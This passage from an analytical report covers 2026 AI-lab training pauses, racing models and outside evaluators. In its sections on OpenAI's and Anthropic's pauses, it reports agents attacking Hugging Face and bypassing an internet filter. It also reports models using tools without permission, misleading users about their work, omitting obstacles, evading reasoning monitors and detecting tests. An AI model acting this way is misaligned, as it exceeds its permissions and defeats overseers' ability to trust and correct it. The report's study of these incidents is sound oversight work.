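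A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, explained why a company worried about danger might still not stop alone (comment on StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every company can believe this about itself. If OpenAI's leaders also put their own company at 80% and everyone else at 60%, neither company stops, even if both would prefer that both stop.

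The new policy still requires Anthropic to wait in some circumstances. A reader commenting on a fictional story, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, quotes an appendix under which Anthropic, while it is ahead, must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has a lead. If the safety work takes eight weeks, Anthropic would have to finish it with a three-month lead but could stop halfway with a four-week lead, even though the model would be equally dangerous. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without knowing what its rivals have yet to release.

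Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and in April said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on X in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of Anthropic. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, even though the company was withholding it from the public.

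### OpenAI's August pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

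OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack and to preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an internal policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI therefore kept a commitment it had made before it knew the consequences of pausing. It is less clear whether it would have done so if the attack had not just embarrassed it in public.

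OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, which added a lasting demand for computing power. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. That is a much better rule than the one Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters were unsafe. It still depends on people following it under pressure, and in September an alert went out but did not stop the model that had triggered it.

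OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's August post gave no launch date for Astra, so it does not show whether the pause delayed the release. The pause evidently caused some disruption. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

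On 19 August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the incidents. The pause had probably begun by 19 August, so outsiders could not tell that Anthropic had paused any training until the company announced it.

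### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. This seems to be the failure that David Robinson described when he resigned. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

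OpenAI had resumed training by 17 November, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg calls the pause brief but says it had only recently ended. If training restarted in November, the pause lasted more than five weeks.

In the same period, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, that persistence sometimes led the model to try to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), which relays reports from Wired and Ars Technica. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's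 head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions.

OpenAI's decision not to launch the model is the best evidence that internal review can stop a launch under competitive pressure. OpenAI cited a test result and acted before the model could harm any customer. But the company was also in the middle of a security crisis, so a launch carried an unusually high risk of further embarrassment, and the same test result might have counted for less in a calmer month. OpenAI also kept part of its investment, because it can use the underlying model as the starting point for later ones.

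On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the day before. That left a gap of nearly two months, during which Anthropic released two new models.

GPT-6.2 shared some of the weaknesses that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report. Leaving out obstacles is close to one of the faults OpenAI had cited in September. OpenAI may have relaxed its standard, or GPT-6.2 may have been much less misleading than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. Scores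 for all three models on the same tests would show which explanation is right.

According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This is a more serious problem for future decisions like this one. If a model behaves better because it detects a test, reviewers may miss problems that should lead them to hold it back.

It is also unclear who can overrule whom at OpenAI. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, but it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the staff group that advises its leaders. In September its leaders decided against a planned launch. OpenAI has not said whether the advisory group could have stopped the launch if the leaders had chosen to go ahead.

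### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, the head of its closest rival called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over computers across the entire internet.

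Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outside evaluators checked that they did.

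Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in an essay that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). He published the essay three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Mink pointed out in The Rundown that Pachocki had not specified what would trigger a pause, how long it would last or who would enforce it.

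Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, called his concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Nvidia sold the chips that AI companies train on, so a slowdown would have reduced its sales. Amodei had an interest too, since a coordinated slowdown would help companies already near the front stay there. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

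### Anthropic's November steps

In a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are all someone needs to copy the model.

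Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead.

He also announced these changes:

- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others.
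- After training any model that is more capable than existing ones, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.
- Anthropic would not put some newer models on general release until it was better at detecting misuse.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the transferred staff came mainly from the teams that build and run models and included several senior leaders. The transfer covers a much wider range of work than OpenAI's long-term safety group did, but it is large compared with that group, which by Daniel Kokotajlo's count never had more than about 30 people. It is also a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than hiring 100 new safety staff would be, because it takes people away from building the next model. An engineer who is good at making models faster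 may still need months to become useful at finding their faults.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. An outsider cannot tell whether the number reflects a thorough search or poor security beforehand without knowing how serious the problems were. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies find when they use AI to search their systems.

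Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explained why he thinks competition can make companies safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts recruits.

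In September, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, copying a safety practice that Anthropic had just adopted. Companies have less reason to copy a practice that slows them down. Amodei concedes that competition also puts real pressure on companies to cut back on safety. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

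### New models kept coming

Google seems to have kept releasing models while its rivals announced delays. It released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a repost and a weak source for anything beyond the dates. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei most wanted to slow.

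These releases do not show that Google was less careful than its rivals, because it may have delayed models without announcing the delays, as Anthropic did for several weeks in August. The three companies look much more alike when judged by what customers could buy.

| 2026 | Delayed or withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back Mythos | |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | |
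| 3 September | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google's four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic delays pretraining | |

According to thezvi's *AI #194*, Fable 5.2 was a major release that Anthropic introduced as the world's most powerful model. Anthropic released it ten days before its stock market listing. The model whose training it postponed would not have gone on sale for some time, so the delay cost Anthropic little or no 2026 revenue.

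### Can anyone check the dates?

Tech Trenches objects to the delay mainly because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Outsiders cannot rule out a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its chips for the later stages of training them, in which case the gap in pretraining would have come anyway.

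Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its public share offering. The prospectus listed a recent decision to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct.

That makes the essay less newsworthy but strengthens the case that the delay is real. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The filing also helps rule out some motives. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its listing, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic had decided on the delay before either event, although they may have influenced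 when Amodei publicised it.

The 14-day wait is harder to check than the delay. If engineers used a new model in its first week to speed up the software that monitors other models, and the same improvement sped up training, Anthropic would have to decide whether that was exempt safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches he does not say that anyone will record which jobs used the model or publish the record.

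The same objections apply to OpenAI, which also supplied the dates for its two-week pause in August and its longer pause in the autumn. Its claim to have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra is a little easier to check, since anyone can see that the model is not on sale, but only OpenAI's staff know how it did in the tests. Staff at either company could expose a false claim, although the October dismissals may make OpenAI's staff less willing to try.

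In September, Amodei acknowledged of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, but thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given them all the access it promised.

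### Is six weeks long enough?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. The figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
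| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so training can use whatever the researchers learn in that time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model.

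Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so it is not neutral, but its result is plausible. A one-off delay to one stage of training will not slow a company much if its other work continues.

The delay may still make the next model safer, because a company that secures its computers before training protects the model's weights from the first day. The useful measure of this is how much harder the weights are to steal in January than they were in November, which Anthropic has not published. Amodei's claim that the delay is very substantial refers to its commercial cost, not to how much it improves safety.

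METR, the organisation that examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic's six-week delay gave up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in late 2025. It also means that safety staff have about half as long as before to study each advance.

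Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but a share index was adding the company at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement of the delay, so it is weak evidence that a company can slow down without losing money. The prospectus is a better guide to what Anthropic itself expected. In it, the company warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue.

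### Models kept inside the company

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable than any on the market but harder to control, and that some might never be released (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories, where the companies could still use them. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases or training.

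Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger. The Hugging Face attack took place during an internal test. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a powerful model that Anthropic never sells could still help build the next one.

The 14-day wait is the only measure either company announced that is aimed directly at that use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers it a small first step. From the fifteenth day, Anthropic can use the new model to develop its successor, even if it has not judged the model safe enough to sell.

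## Experiments and models on whether racing reduces safety

Anthropic's six-week delay and the cuts at Uber, NASA and OpenAI each have several possible explanations. An organization in a race may also have poor managers or too little money, and its history alone rarely shows which factor mattered most. The airline and nuclear studies compared many companies, but they measured profits and ownership, not how closely rivals were racing. Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of racing by building mathematical models in which nothing else changes, running experiments, or studying real settings where rivalry or time pressure varied.

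### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

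Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team wins safely, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and its AI would then be safe with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when:

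s − d = s(1 − e), which gives s = d/e

The leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. If it chose more than d/e, the runner-up would gain by choosing less safety and overtaking it. Choosing less would add danger for no benefit, because the leader is already winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.2, or concede and expect a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of almost 0.6, for an expected payoff of almost 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would get by conceding.

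If the enmity is 1 and the lead is still 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader chooses complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Anthropic's current policy is similar in that it requires the company to delay for safety only while it is ahead.

These results depend heavily on the scoring rule, which assumes that a team always gets faster by cutting safety. Cutting reviewers may save no time if they catch faults that would have delayed the launch anyway. The model also has a single winner and no customers, courts or regulators to punish one that is unsafe. Each team chooses its safety level once, as a single number that covers staff, testing time and independence. The model therefore gives a reason why a close race could weaken safety review, but it does not show that this happens or which part of the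 review a company would cut first.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when teams know less about each other. This table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
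| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their relative positions, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. A team that does not know its position gains less, on average, from the same cut. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, so the researchers suggest encouraging teams to merge.

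### When racing stops

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and react to each other. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Companies can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

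In the simplest version, risk is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The stable outcomes depend on how λ compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Danger (λ) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

Below the first cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing even after allowing for the danger. Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off pacing, but a company that slows down alone gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down alone is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing 0.3448, so the leader keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%. Both companies will pace only if each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing immediately.

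Above the second cutoff, the danger is so high that the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Companies already too far ahead of safety may still race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If safety improves faster, at g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger. This supports funding more safety research, although no company in the model controls how fast safety improves.

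Companies can also hide a new model before releasing it. Between the cutoffs, pacing then survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a big lead before its rival can react. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay pacing can survive is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it adds danger. In a race with only one decision, knowing about a rival can only affect how much safety a team gives up. In a continuing race, knowing about a rival also lets companies reward restraint and respond to cheating. AI companies release models every few months, so a continuing race seems closer to the real industry. But companies can see little of each other's unreleased work. For example, Anthropic had paused some of its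 training for weeks in August 2026 before it told anyone outside the company.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study companies that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, there is a limit to how far the race can go. The companies may race until disaster is certain if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop.

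Greater danger does not discourage racing in every model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gets a huge prize and everyone else gets little, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors rush to deploy. Competitors expect ruin if they lose, so they prefer a slim chance of winning and surviving. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company that falls behind still earns money and has something to lose. Both results may therefore be right for different kinds of races. Rivals selling similar subscriptions have more reason to stop than rivals who believe second place is worthless.

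### How much danger does competition add?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, identifies two reasons why a company goes faster than the industry as a whole would choose. A faster company is more likely to win the main commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, then removes each reason from the model separately.

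| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each company bears all the danger it creates | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If companies first bear all the danger they create, removing the prize accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The prize has a larger effect when companies don't bear all the danger they create, and vice versa, so neither percentage is a good measure of the effect of competition by itself.

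The starting figures are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Eli Lifland belongs to. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The result shows how large a role competition could play if that example were right.

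Gan's calculation of safety spending is more relevant to safety teams. If a rule made every company raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the racing companies would also raise research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A larger safety team would still help, but its company would use some of the extra safety to go faster. The model does not show whether racing shrinks safety teams, because he fixes safety's share in advance.

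*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

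With few competitors, giving each company more resources can make it safer, because it can invest in both speed and safety. NASA had a similar experience in the 1960s, when the race with the Soviet Union brought it money as well as pressure. With many competitors, however, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

The models differ on whether having more competitors is worse. In Polborn's earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players do not know how far they can go before they threaten everyone's survival. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. In the main version of Gan's model, by contrast, companies spend 11% of their computing power on research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and the maximum of 95% when there are four.

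The two sources also differ on what happens when one company slows down. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down too if they believe the company's commitment. In Gan's baseline, rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. The public record from late 2026 cannot show which is right, because it leaves out any delays that companies did not announce.

### An experiment with two-player races

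*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online test of how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. After dropouts, failed comprehension tests and other exclusions, 338 remained in the main analysis. Each player ran an imaginary technology company against one opponent.

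In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 units, and two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7. But very small leads were worth a lot, because a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe opponent would win the whole prize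 with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units.

The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and a taste for gambling did not predict who chose it. A group facing a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The regression results suggest that this group chose Unsafe more often, but a figure caption in the paper reports the opposite.

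The results about competition come from analyses the researchers devised after those predictions failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others in general, the increase in odds for a player who had just chosen Safe was much smaller, about a third, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

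The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with players who were further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

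Every player had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been safer without one. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas an AI company can pass much of it on to the public. The game had no reviewers to object to an Unsafe choice. The experiment gives some support to the idea that companies copy a rival's risk-taking, but it provides almost no evidence about how a company treats its safety staff.

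*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that compete over a risky technology. In the model, falling behind does not always encourage risk. The lagging country does not use the technology unless it catches up, provided that the countries are only moderately hostile or the lagging country is not very capable.

### Rivalry and quality in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a real race among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Once a team has its data, it can publish quickly or spend longer refining its model of the protein. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records objective measures of the quality of each finished structure.

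Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The more promising proteins drew more competing teams, which finished faster and produced worse structures. Important proteins may be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's promise and faster, poorer work was weaker, which suggests that rivalry explains at least part of the pattern.

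This study is better evidence about rivalry than any of the company histories, because it covers many projects in one field and measures quality the same way for all of them. Refining a protein structure is also like testing a finished AI model, since both come late in a project and delay its release. However, the scientists who wanted to publish also judged whether the work was good enough, so the study cannot show whether separate reviewers would have resisted the pressure. A poor protein structure is also much less dangerous than a faulty car or AI model, so the scientists had less reason to be careful.

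### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do not work for the companies whose drugs they judge. Since a 1992 law, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency has aimed to decide most applications by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that, after the law, many approvals came in the last weeks before a deadline.

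One study compared drugs approved in the two months before their FDA review deadlines with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

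FDA officials said in a letter to the journal that the study's data contained errors and that the corrected data did not support its conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but stood by their main finding. The original figures are therefore best treated as a sign of a possible problem, not as a measure of its size. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of colleagues published a more detailed analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems after a drug went on sale. They also found signs that deadlines had cut short discussions late in a review.

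Drugs that raise difficult questions may both take longer to review and cause more problems later, but that cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review. The FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve just before a deadline, however, so the groups may still differ in some hidden way.

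The deadlines came from an agreement between the government and the drug industry, not from a rival's launch, so the study is about schedule pressure in general. It still bears on safety teams because these reviewers had far more independence than anyone at OpenAI or Boeing. If they made worse decisions when time was short, independence alone would not have protected the one-week test of GPT-4o from schedule pressure. An AI company's reviewers would also need the authority to move the launch date.

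## Outside evaluators and laws on the review of AI models

An AI company in the United States or the European Union can release a model as soon as its leaders decide to, whereas a drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new medicine in the United States. Since 2025, lawmakers have attached some duties to the decision to release a model, and since September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices.

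### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside embedded evaluators access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators who receive only the finished model cannot see those procedures. Starting earlier should also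 ease schedule pressure, because less of the work would fall in the last week before release.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas AI companies choose which evaluators to invite. The role Amodei described does not include stopping a launch.

### METR's access to Anthropic

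Anthropic announced its first arrangement giving outside evaluators employee-like access on 15 October, with the nonprofit METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the six separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

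Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. NDTV reports that these terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

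The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it had been able to share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to favour a launch.

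METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An internal reviewer could not normally have published that conclusion. But the disagreement became public almost four months after 15 July, about as long as the usual gap between major releases.

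### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations for what it called a first phase. thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
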